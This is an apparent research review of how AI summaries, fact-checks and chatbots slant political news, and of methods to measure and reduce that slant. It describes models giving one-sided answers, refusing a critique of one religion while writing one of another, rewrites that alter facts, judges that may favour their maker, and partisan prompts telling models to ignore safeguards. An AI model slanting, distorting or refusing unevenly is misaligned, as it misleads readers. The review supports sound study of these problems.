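A slanted summary does harm only if someone reads it, fails to allow for its slant, and changes a belief or a choice because of it. The Reuters Institute's survey implies that only about 3% of people use chatbots for news each week and ask them for summaries, though this figure excludes browser summaries. Some of those readers will already agree with the slant, and others will notice it and allow for it.

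The effect also depends on what people would otherwise have read. Someone who reads a softened summary of a Fox News article instead of the article sees less slant. Most of the experiments compare a slanted text with a more neutral one or with no text. They show how much a summary can influence readers, but not whether it influences them more than the article it replaces.

### A summary read once

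The closest test of unprompted slant uses history instead of news. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, had 1,912 Americans read summaries of the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. The summaries came from either Wikipedia or GPT-4o, and all were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

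| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, no political instruction | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

*Cohen's d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A *d* of 0.14 means that a random reader of the default GPT-4o summaries would be more liberal than a random Wikipedia reader about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the summaries had no effect. Shu and colleagues describe this as a shift from a moderate stance to a somewhat liberal one, but only because 3.47 and 3.57 fall on either side of 3.5.

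The default summaries had half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones, which is a lot for a model given no political instruction. Slant may not fully explain their effect, since GPT-4o's texts could also have been clearer or more vivid than Wikipedia's. The default summaries had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately, but a third of the sample is too small to detect such a small effect reliably. The liberal framing moved all three groups by about 0.2 points, while the conservative framing significantly moved only conservatives.

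One-sided summaries on a search page had an effect of similar size. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results about four debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary, and others had one that stressed either benefits or harms.

| Outcome | Benefit summary vs none (*d*) | Harm summary vs none (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
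| Attitude to the issue | 0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intended behaviour | 0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Support for a policy | 0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the summaries influenced all three outcomes, but for behaviour and policy, only the summaries warning of harm clearly did so. Their main test would give a positive result even if just one kind of summary worked. The results also don't show that warnings persuade better than promises, because the difference between the two kinds was not significant.

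Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle, but they didn't have a larger effect on intentions or policy support. The benefit summaries had more effect on people who knew less about the issue and on people who trusted AI more. For the harm summaries, familiarity with the issue made no clear difference to attitudes.

This experiment shows that a one-sided summary changes minds compared with no summary. It did not include a balanced summary, so it does not show how much of that change a balanced one would have avoided.

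### Do people believe a fact-check from the other side?

Slanted summaries and fact-checks mostly do change what readers believe. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 705 Americans. Each participant rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale. Four headlines were true and four were false, and two of each favoured Democrats. Participants then asked a chatbot about each headline at least once and rated their trust in the headline again.

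The researchers built a left-wing and a right-wing chatbot from GPT-5.1. One could search only left-leaning outlets, such as the Guardian and Mother Jones, and the other only right-leaning ones, such as Fox News and Breitbart. The researchers also instructed each chatbot to reflect its side's ideology, but required both to consult fact-checking sites where possible. Participants saw a list of example outlets but no political label. In the first experiment everyone used both chatbots, and in the second they each chose one.

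| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, both chatbots (412 people) | Change in trust, chosen chatbot (293 people) |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline reduced trust about as much as a correct one increased it. Wrong verdicts on false headlines had less effect, perhaps because participants already doubted many of those headlines. The study by He and colleagues reports effect sizes as Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random rating from one set is higher than a random rating from the other, minus the chance that it is lower. Delta ranged from 0.37 to 0.54 for correct verdicts and from 0.14 to 0.42 for wrong ones.

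The chatbot's politics made little difference. In the first experiment, trust in true headlines rose slightly more when the chatbot was on the participant's side, but the difference was negligible (a delta of 0.11). For false headlines there was no such difference. The chatbot's distance mattered mainly when the headline was also politically distant from the reader. The researchers measured both distances in steps on a seven-point scale, and their model gives the effect of each extra step between reader and chatbot on the change in trust in a true headline:

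0.099 − 0.051 × (steps between reader and headline)

The chatbot's politics make almost no difference when the headline is two steps away. When the headline is four steps away, each extra step between reader and chatbot lowers trust by about 0.1 points, which is still small next to an average gain of 0.93.

When participants could choose a chatbot, 89% of liberals picked the left-wing one and 64% of conservatives picked the right-wing one. So people may rarely consult a fact-checker from the other side, even though they would mostly believe it.

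The size of these changes is less certain than their direction. The experiment had no control group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some participants may have changed their ratings because they thought the researchers expected it. The wrong verdicts were the chatbots' own mistakes, not randomly assigned, so they were probably more common for headlines that were harder to judge. Participants gave both ratings in the same short session, so the experiment cannot show whether the changes last.

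In the 2024 experiment, ChatGPT's fact-checks did not make readers better at telling true headlines from false ones. The model used, GPT-3.5, recognised few of the true headlines. He et al. suggest that the chatbots in their own study helped more because they could search the web and answer questions, while participants in the 2024 experiment saw only screenshots.

These figures also suggest how much a biased fact-checker could affect trust. In the first experiment, calling a true headline true instead of false raised trust in it by 0.93 + 0.96 = 1.89 points on the five-point scale. If a chatbot wrongly rejected 10% of one party's true headlines and 15% of the other's, average trust in the two parties' true headlines would differ by 0.05 × 1.89, or about 0.09 points. This small average gap would come from a large loss of trust in a few true stories.

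### Conversations with a partisan chatbot

A conversation can change people's views more than a single text can. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 299 Democrats and Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without telling them that it might be biased. Participants exchanged three to twenty messages with it in each of two tasks.

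In one task, participants gave their opinions on four obscure topics before and after the conversation. Conservatives tend to support two of them, including covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than a standard marriage. Liberals tend to support the other two, including multifamily housing. The table shows how far each biased model moved opinions compared with the neutral one, as coefficients from an ordinal logistic regression. Positive numbers mean a shift to the right.

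| Participants and topic | Liberal model | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative topic | −0.85 | +0.98 |
| Republicans, conservative topic | −0.79 | +0.19 (not significant) |
| Democrats, liberal topic | +0.01 (not significant) | +1.44 |
| Republicans, liberal topic | +0.20 (not significant) | +1.42 |

A coefficient of 0.98 means the odds of a larger shift to the right were about 2.7 times as high as with the neutral model. The liberal model probably had no extra effect on liberal topics because the neutral model had already moved both parties to the left on those topics.

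In the other task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money between four services and could revise their budget after talking to the model. Democrats who used the conservative model cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans who used the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points and gave education 5.0 points more. The model influenced participants who noticed its bias no less than those who didn't, but it influenced those who said they knew more about AI slightly less. Participants were not randomly assigned to these groups, so other differences between them could explain the results.

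Multiplying the opinion coefficients by √3/π, a common approximation, converts them to *d*. The significant coefficients become roughly 0.4 to 0.8, well above the 0.13 to 0.28 for texts that people read once. Part of this gap arises because Fisher and colleagues measured how much each person's opinion changed. Such changes usually vary less from person to person than opinions themselves, and less variation makes *d* larger.

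The budget task is weak evidence about summaries, because 48% of participants asked the model for its opinion, and people reading a summary do not ask for advice. The opinion task is closer, since about 81% of participants began by asking what the topic was, as they might ask a search engine. But they then asked more questions, and the model could argue for one side in each answer. The researchers had also told the model which side to take on each topic, and no source article limited what it could say. The results are therefore most relevant to people who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar issue, such as an obscure ballot measure, and least relevant to those who ask it to summarise an article on a subject they know well.

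### Do readers notice when a model has slanted an article?

Readers can try to allow for slant if they notice it, but they may not notice. Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Rewrites the News*, had models rewrite an article about local emergency managers who no longer count on help from FEMA, the American disaster agency. The four versions combined neutral or extreme language with balanced or one-sided framing. Each of the 225 participants read one of these versions or the original, with 45 people per text.

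Participants rated how much the arguments favoured one side on a seven-point scale, and the balanced and one-sided versions both averaged 5.40. Ratings of bias ranged only from 4.80 to 5.36, and no two versions differed significantly. The paper's abstract reports that extreme language lowered trust, but before participants learned that a model had rewritten the article, they rated the two extreme versions slightly more trustworthy (5.44 and 5.42) than the neutral ones (5.27 and 5.20).

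Readers' emotions changed more. On a five-point scale, disgust rose from 2.62 for the original to 3.36 for both extreme versions. Anxiety rose from 2.84 to 3.53 for the extreme, one-sided version, while surprise fell from 3.73 to 3.02. Which version people read explained 6% of the variation in disgust and surprise and 4% in anxiety (η²).

The flat ratings could mean that readers cannot see one-sidedness, or that many participants were not reading carefully. The second explanation is plausible because the researchers discarded 115 of the 225 written answers as copied, off-topic, machine-written or otherwise unusable. They also used only one article and did not ask whether it changed anyone's view of FEMA.

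Telling people about the rewriting did not help them identify bias either. Average trust fell by about 0.26 points (*d* = 0.21), although the abstract says disclosure improved it. Participants also saw the original article at that stage, so they may have been reacting to the comparison rather than to the use of AI.

### Summaries of what other people think

A summary can also influence readers by misrepresenting how many people hold each view. Govers, Sew and colleagues (*Narratives and Perspectives*, 2026) had 144 people read simulated social media threads on political topics. Some saw an AI estimate of what percentage of commenters agreed or disagreed, and others saw a written summary of the arguments. The percentages made people conform to the majority more than the comments alone did. The written summaries made polarised threads seem more balanced than they were, and people changed their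 opinions less. According to the CHI 2026 map's review of the paper, GPT-4.5 wrote the threads, and neither tool significantly affected people's willingness to join the discussion.

Suppose 18 of 20 commenters support a higher minimum wage. A summary with one sentence for each side represents the arguments fairly but hides the majority. A display of "90% agree" is accurate, but it also pressures readers to agree. Both formats lead readers to different opinions than the comments alone would have, and it isn't obvious which result is better. If the majority is wrong, a summary that hides it could even help.

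In two experiments in simulated social media, AI summaries improved the quality of people's comments but made them take part less (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026, *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*).

### How does this slant compare with the slant in real products?

The experimental texts and the browser summaries have not been measured on a common scale, so their effects can only be compared roughly. Suppose the liberal summaries in Shu and colleagues' experiment were one point to the left of Wikipedia on Xia and colleagues' five-step scale, and that the effect on opinion is proportional to the slant. Edge moved the average text 0.044 points to the left, so the expected effect would be 0.044 times the experiment's 0.28, or a *d* of about 0.01. An experiment would need about 100,000 readers in each group to detect that reliably.

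The average is less relevant to someone who reads only one side's news. Edge softened 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones, mostly by one point. On the same assumptions, its summaries would persuade readers less than the original articles would, by a *d* of about 0.15 for right-leaning articles and about 0.10 for left-leaning ones. Scoring errors probably exaggerate both figures.

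Chatbot answers to political questions may be much closer in slant to the experimental texts. In the Washington Post's test, most of GPT-5.5's answers gave only left-leaning arguments. A reader who asks a chatbot whether to support a policy could therefore see about as much slant as the participants in these experiments did.

Small effects could also add up, since each experiment tested a short exposure and people may read summaries every day. Or readers could get used to a tool's slant and start to discount it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) studies a different case, in which an AI system rewrites or explains the posts that people exchange. In its mathematical model and in simulations on real social network data, the network could amplify the AI's bias and move collective opinion.

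As a simplified example, suppose everyone's opinion is 20% their own starting view and 80% what they hear from others, and the AI shifts every message by 0.01 to the left. People then pass on opinions that have already shifted, and the AI shifts them again. The average opinion's total shift x settles where x = 0.8(x + 0.01), which gives 0.04, four times the original bias. Slant in news summaries would build up like this only if readers passed it on to one another and the AI kept adding to it.

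### What a softened summary can leave out

Making a summary less slanted can also make it less informative. Suppose an article reports that a factory owner ignored three safety warnings before a fire killed nine workers. The summary "nine workers died in a factory fire after safety concerns" sounds calmer but leaves out who was responsible. A scoring model might rate it as closer to the centre. But the summary has lost the fact that explains why people are angry, not just an opinion like "job-killing" in an article about the minimum wage.

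Models often change the tone in this way. The older models that Alessa and colleagues tested turned about a tenth of all interviews from negative to neutral, and Edge toned down most angry articles. Neither result shows how often the summaries also lost a fact about urgency or blame, so the size of that problem is unknown.

In Khatiwada and colleagues' study, the neutral rewrites of articles tended to contain fewer direct quotations, which often convey how worried people are. When rewriting one article, which the researchers did not use in the experiment, a model left out that the attacker in a bombing was Egyptian. The travel ban discussed in the article did not cover Egypt, so the rewrite lacked a fact readers needed to judge the argument for the ban.

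Neutral wording does not necessarily make readers calmer. People who read the neutral versions of the FEMA article reported slightly more anger, disgust and anxiety than those who read the original, though the differences were not significant. The original may have had little heated language to remove.

Softer summaries can still be useful to people who would otherwise avoid distressing news. Khatiwada and colleagues asked participants about summaries that use less upsetting language without changing the facts, and 29% said they would be comfortable relying on them. Another 34% would be comfortable if the summaries were clearly labeled, and 25% if a human checked them. The remaining responses included 9% who rejected the idea. But the question was about summaries that keep the facts the same, and readers would have to open the article to check whether a real summary does.

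## Can the slant be reduced without distorting the source?

Researchers can make a model's political answers more even-handed, and they can make its summaries keep more of an author's framing, but no study covered here shows a method that does both for news. The most successful training method was never tested on summaries or fact-checks. When models reworded partisan headlines, the version that won over readers from the other side was also the one that raters more often thought had changed the facts.

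### Neutrality or fidelity?

Suppose a newspaper column argues that a higher minimum wage is long overdue and never mentions the forecast job losses. A tool designed to be neutral might write that supporters and opponents disagree about the increase. This accurately describes the debate but misrepresents the column, which takes a side. A tool designed to be faithful to the source might write that the increase is long overdue, which presents the columnist's opinion as fact.

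Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) argue in *P3Sum* that a good summary preserves the author's perspective, and that changing it misinforms readers about what the author meant. Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025), in *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, give the example of a journalist who quoted NGOs' harsh criticism of an American climate plan word for word. A summary saying only that the NGOs criticised the plan would be accurate, but it would leave out how harsh they were, which the journalist had chosen to report.

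The case for neutral summaries is that readers may not notice a slant, and one-sided summaries shifted people's opinions in experiments. Liscio and colleagues themselves warn that preserving moral language may reinforce stereotypes or polarise readers. They suggest showing a neutral summary next to one that keeps the source's framing.

Attributing opinions partly resolves the conflict between reducing slant and representing the source accurately. A summary that says "The columnist calls the rise long overdue" is faithful to the column without endorsing it. The summary still leaves out the forecast of lost jobs, but that omission is more acceptable from a button that summarises one page than from a chatbot that picks its own sources.

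A headline has little room for attribution, and many people read it without reading the article. Neutral wording therefore suits headlines better than attribution does, as long as it keeps the article's conclusion about whether a claim is true. Changing "false claim" to "disputed claim" makes a headline milder but less accurate.

A fact-checker should follow the evidence, and its error rates should be similar for both sides. It should not preserve the claimant's slant or place its verdict halfway between the parties.

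### Training a model to treat both sides alike

Asking for objectivity did not reliably remove bias from verdicts or from the combined FairNews summaries, and ablation left some texts partisan. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed the model itself in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. Their method, Political Consistency Training, aims to reduce differences in tone, caveats and effort between answers about left-wing and right-wing subjects. In one such case, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity on request but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered narrower criticisms.

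To measure such differences, the researchers paired 50 left-wing subjects with right-wing ones, such as Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan. They asked each model to describe or argue how good, bad, right or wrong each subject is, in five wordings, which produced 1,000 pairs of answers. GPT-5.5 then judged the answers in two ways:

- For *sentiment consistency*, it read both answers together and looked for differences in framing, such as hedging only one side's facts. Its instructions listed 38 techniques.
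- For *helpfulness consistency*, it read each answer separately and rated how fully it did what the user had asked.

A model can score well on either measure alone without being fair. If it hedges every answer, its framing will be consistent but its answers will be useless. Claude 3 Opus, an old model, had the highest sentiment score of any commercial model (48.6%) but a helpfulness score of only 24.4%. A model that eagerly argues for whatever the prompt suggests will seem helpful, but it may use harsher or more manipulative language about one side.

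The name "helpfulness consistency" is misleading because the score averages all answers instead of comparing the two sides. A model could score 50% by partly helping both sides or by helping only one. At a score of 95%, the gap between them can be at most about 10 points.

The training worked as follows:

1. A language model picked about 500 topics with a clear left-right divide from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues.
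2. For helpfulness, the researchers used 500 prompts asking how good or bad a left-wing or right-wing position, policy or person is.
3. For balance, they used 500 prompts of the form "Tell me about" a topic. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two reference answers to each, one with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant.
4. Qwen3-14B, the model in training, answered the prompts, and Gemini scored its answers. On the balance prompts, it judged where each answer fell between the two references and whether the answer was helpful.
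5. The training made answers with higher rewards more likely.

On the balance prompts, the reward is a product:

reward = balance × helpfulness

An answer scores 4 for balance if it falls at the midpoint between the references, 2 if it leans slightly and 1 if it leans strongly. It scores 3 for helpfulness if it is substantive, 1 if it is fence-sitting and 0 if it is broken. The last column shows the result of adding the two scores instead.

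| Answer | Balance | Helpfulness | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and substantive | 4 | 3 | 12 | 7 |
| Slight lean, substantive | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Balanced but fence-sitting | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Strong lean, substantive | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Balanced but broken | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Multiplying the scores gives the model no reward for a broken answer, and a third as much for fence-sitting as for a balanced, substantive answer. Adding them could reward a broken answer as much as a substantive but slanted one.

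Training raised Qwen3-14B's sentiment consistency from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best current commercial model on both measures, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. Prompting helped much less: when Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that its maker, Anthropic, uses in its chatbot, sentiment consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

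A perfect sentiment score may not be desirable. One pair is systemic racism and rugged individualism, and another is empathy and logic. A fair account of how bad systemic racism is need not resemble a fair account of how bad rugged individualism is.

The training also defines balance as the midpoint between two texts written by Gemini. If the right-wing text is further from the centre than the left-wing one, the midpoint will be right of centre. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model would inherit such an error. They checked that the two texts differed clearly and that each leaned the intended way, but this does not show that the texts were equally far from the centre.

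### Would this training help with news?

Phan and colleagues did not test summarising or fact-checking, as none of their test prompts supplies an article or asks whether a claim is true. The prompt closest to a fact-check asks for evidence that a subject is good or bad, and the trained model's sentiment consistency was lower on that wording (52.2%) than on the other four.

The rewards could make a model worse at news tasks. A model that has learned to write at the midpoint might soften a partisan column that it should report faithfully. The helpfulness prompts reward a model for making whichever case the user requests, whereas a fact-checker must be willing to reject a claim. It is unknown whether either problem occurs, but researchers could find out by having Qwen3-14B summarise the same left-leaning and right-leaning articles before and after the training.

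### Can language models judge the improvement?

Gemini scored the answers during training, so the model might have learned to get high scores from Gemini without becoming fairer. To guard against this, Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as the judge for the main results, then repeated the evaluation with three other judges, including Gemini. The trained model's high scores did not depend on having Gemini as the judge, since it had the highest average score under all four judges and Gemini rated its sentiment consistency lower (56.6%) than GPT-5.5 did.

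They also report that the ranking of models is the same under every judge, but only first place stays the same. Among the six commercial models in this check, GPT-5.5 ranked first when it was the judge and fourth under each of the other three judges. The differences are small, but they are a reason not to let a model grade its own maker's products.

*Clash of Languages* (2026) describes a direct test for such favouritism. Three judges graded the same 2,419 pairs of answers, and the researchers compared the grades each judge gave its own answers with the grades the other two gave them. The judges disagreed mainly in particular languages and topics, so a judge that seems reliable on average may still be unreliable on, say, immigration.

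Other checks compare models with people. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three model judges and three people rated the same 100 political answers. The models' average ratings had a correlation of 0.626 with the people's, so they account for only about 39% of the variation in the human ratings, though the researchers had deliberately chosen the kind of answer on which the model judges agreed least.

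*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of international conflicts, uses several safeguards in its scoring. Its main judge never scored a model from its own family, a second judge from another company rescored everything, and two people rated 50 pairs of answers without seeing the judges' scores. The researchers also hid the countries' names from both judges for some pairs, which changed the scores only slightly. A news study could similarly hide the names of outlets and parties.

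These safeguards still cannot detect a lean that all the judges share, as the three judges in *PoliticsBench* did.

### Summaries that keep the author's slant

P3Sum, an early system, was designed to give a summary the same political label as its article. It uses a *diffusion* model, which starts with random noise for the whole summary and refines it over 1,000 steps. At each step, a classifier estimates whether the draft leans left, centre or right. The system then adjusts the draft's numbers S in the direction that makes the article's own label y more likely:

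S′ = S + λ∇f(y | S)

f is the classifier's score for that label, ∇f is the direction in which the score rises fastest, and λ sets the size of the adjustment. The model works on the whole summary at once, so the classifier can score a complete draft rather than only its first few words.

P3Sum's summaries received the same political label as the original article in 54% to 55% of cases on three collections of news. The best competitor matched the article's label in 49% to 54% of cases. It was the language model Vicuna on two of the collections and BRIO, an older summariser, on the third. Liu and colleagues report a relative improvement of up to 13.7%, but the largest absolute gain was under 7 percentage points. The same classifier guided P3Sum and graded the summaries, which gave P3Sum an advantage.

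Even the modest success rate is hard to interpret. By the same measure, human-written summaries changed the article's stance in 57% of cases in one collection and 61% in another. In the second, 38% of the summaries supposedly moved from left to right. Human writers are unlikely to have done this so often. The classifier probably labels short texts differently from long ones, which would also mean that older systems changed the stance of fewer articles than reported.

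Liu and colleagues also point out that the method can be misused. Anyone who replaced the article's label with "right" or "left" could use it to slant every summary in the same direction.

Liscio and colleagues tried to preserve *moral framing*, meaning language that presents an action as right or wrong, in news summaries. They used 400 news articles in which people had marked the morally loaded words, and tested five prompts on 60 of the articles. Crowd workers highlighted the morally framed passages in each article and rated how well each summary preserved them. Eight media and communication experts gave overall ratings to the summaries of 24 articles. The table shows the results for Llama 3 70B, with both ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

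| Prompt | Moral words kept | Crowd rating | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the article | 5.9 | 3.15 | 2.83 |
| Preserve its moral framing | 6.5 | 3.22 | 3.46 |
| Find the moral words first, then keep them | 7.3 | 3.20 | 3.67 |
| Keep the words a trained classifier found | 8.8 | 3.40 | 3.96 |
| Keep the words people had marked | 10.0 | 3.33 | 3.71 |

The classifier's list worked best with both groups, although it was far from accurate. Automatic measures of summary quality barely changed. The experts clearly preferred all four special prompts to the ordinary one, but 24 articles were too few to rank the four.

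Some prompts also introduced bias. When the model had looked for moral words itself, 23% of the experts' comments explaining their ratings were about moral language added to neutral passages, compared with 2% when a classifier had listed the words. A model told to preserve an article's judgements may therefore add its own unless something outside the model identifies which words to keep.

Summaries using the classifier's list also kept more quotations, 3.4 on average compared with 1.2 in the ordinary summaries and 4.3 in the articles. Keeping quotations makes it clear who is speaking, but it also preserves slant, since outlets often choose quotations that favour one side. Liscio and colleagues did not compare left-wing and right-wing articles, so their method could still preserve one side's framing better than the other's.

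### Resisting a slanted instruction

A summary can also be slanted because someone asked for it to be. In *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Panchagnula, Coburn and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models transcripts of 100 videos of congressional debates. Some prompts asked for a neutral summary and others for a liberal or conservative one. The researchers then compared two ways of making the models resist the partisan prompts.

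The first was a reasoning prompt, which told the model to identify the policy, list the arguments for and against it, plan a neutral opening and commit to neutrality. The second was *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of summaries, one preferred and one rejected. It adjusts the model to increase

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.1(a − b)))

where a and b are how much the log-probability of the preferred and the rejected summary has risen since training began. The model therefore learns to favour the preferred kind of summary without needing a special prompt. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, rated the neutrality of the results from 1 to 5.

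| Model | Neutral prompt | Partisan prompt | With reasoning prompt | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4.66 | 1.20 | 4.57 | 4.37 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.60 | 1.66 | 4.30 | 4.08 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.64 | 2.46 | 3.85 | 4.29 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 3.85 | 1.56 | 3.20 | 4.08 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 4.47 | 1.70 | 4.86 | 3.08 |
| Average | 4.24 | 1.72 | 4.16 | 3.98 |

Both methods removed most of the slant. The reasoning prompt removed slightly more on average but less for two of the five models, so neither method is clearly better.

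Panchagnula and colleagues also tried stronger partisan prompts that told the models to ignore their safeguards. They then had each model criticise its own summary for loaded language and rewrite it. The rewriting raised the average score from 2.47 to 4.49, or to 4.56 when they included the reasoning prompt from the start. The abstract compares 4.56 with a baseline of 2.14, but that baseline does not match the published average for either kind of partisan prompt.

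The reasoning prompt's success is consistent with the failure of objectivity prompts in other studies, because the slant here came from an obvious instruction that a second instruction could cancel. There is no such instruction to cancel when a model drops "job-killing" more often than "long-overdue". A debate in Congress also usually contains arguments from both sides. A partisan article may contain only one side's arguments, so a model told to list both sides' might have to invent some. No people rated the summaries, and a neutrality score would not show whether one side's best argument was missing.

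### Do readers trust reworded news more?

A scoring model may rate a text as more neutral without readers seeing a difference. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst used ten MSNBC opinion headlines, each with a short description, that conservatives had rated as especially untrustworthy. OpenAI's o3-mini reworded them for two experiments. For the first, with 176 conservatives, it only replaced charged words, such as changing "attack" to "criticism" in "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act". For the second, with 176 conservatives and 172 liberals, it could restructure whole sentences and attribute opinions to others.

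The researchers repeated both experiments with simulated readers. For each one, o3-mini received a real participant's profile and answered as that person. The table shows the effect of rewording on conservatives.

| Rewording and outcome | Real readers | Simulated readers |
|---|---|---|
| Softer words: perceived bias (0–6) | −0.09 (not significant) | −0.44 |
| Softer words: trust (1–7) | +0.05 (not significant) | +0.27 |
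| Reframed: perceived bias (0–6) | −0.34 | −0.96 |
| Reframed: trust (1–7) | +0.37 | +0.54 |

Softer words made no clear difference to real readers. Another group of conservatives rated the softened headlines as slightly less biased (59 instead of 63 out of 100), but they saw both versions side by side, unlike readers of a news site. Reframing raised trust slightly, including among liberals (+0.16).

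The reframed headlines may have gained trust by becoming less accurate. Conservative raters who compared the new versions with the originals said the factual claims had changed in 24% of judgements for the softer words and 38% for the reframed headlines. One model rewrite in the instructions changed "None of us are safe from a lawless White House" to "Concerns grow over unlawful actions by the current White House". The rewrite is calmer, but it adds the claim that concern is growing.

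Feroz and Kunst report that the effect on trust remained after they adjusted for how similar in meaning raters found the two versions of each headline. But both versions have the same similarity score, so adjusting for it can hardly change the difference in trust between them. It would be better to test whether the effect also appears for headlines whose facts raters thought were unchanged.

The second prompt also asked for "a conservative communication style". The gain may therefore come from writing for a particular audience rather than from writing neutrally. The study did not test whether rewording right-wing headlines works on liberals.

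All six models used as simulated readers predicted that softer words would work, so a company that tested its product only on them would have mistaken a useless change for an effective one.

### What publishers and product makers can check and disclose

A product maker first has to say which standard its tool should meet, because otherwise auditors cannot judge whether softening an article is a success or a fault. For summaries, the maker could then publish how often the tool softens left-leaning and right-leaning articles, and how often it slants neutral ones in each direction. An overall average can hide uneven treatment of the two sides, as it did for Edge in the audit by Xia and colleagues.

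To reliably detect a difference between softening 30% of one side's articles and 40% of the other's, such an audit needs about 350 slanted articles from each side. With the browser audit's mix of articles, that means collecting about 2,000. Results for single outlets are less precise. With 50 slanted articles from one newspaper, a softening rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. People from both parties should also label some of the texts, so that the auditor can correct for uneven scoring errors.

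Publishers can check summaries for distortions that a left-right score does not measure. Their journalists know which facts and quotations matter in an article, so they can see whether a summary has dropped the name of the person responsible or turned a quoted opinion into a fact. When a search engine or news app rewrites a headline, it could also show the original. For fact-checks, the useful figures are the error rates for each political side.

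Some causes of slant are visible only to the company. It could disclose the instructions it gives the model, the sites it cannot or will not summarise, and any deals with publishers that affect which sources it cites. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether Edge's treatment of right-leaning articles comes from the model or from Microsoft's instructions, or why browsers refused to open Breitbart.

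An audit also goes out of date when the model changes. In Phan and colleagues' tests, the average of the two consistency scores was 64.7% for GPT-5, 43.0% for GPT-5.2 and 57.2% for GPT-5.5. A company would therefore need to repeat its audit with each new model and state which version it tested.
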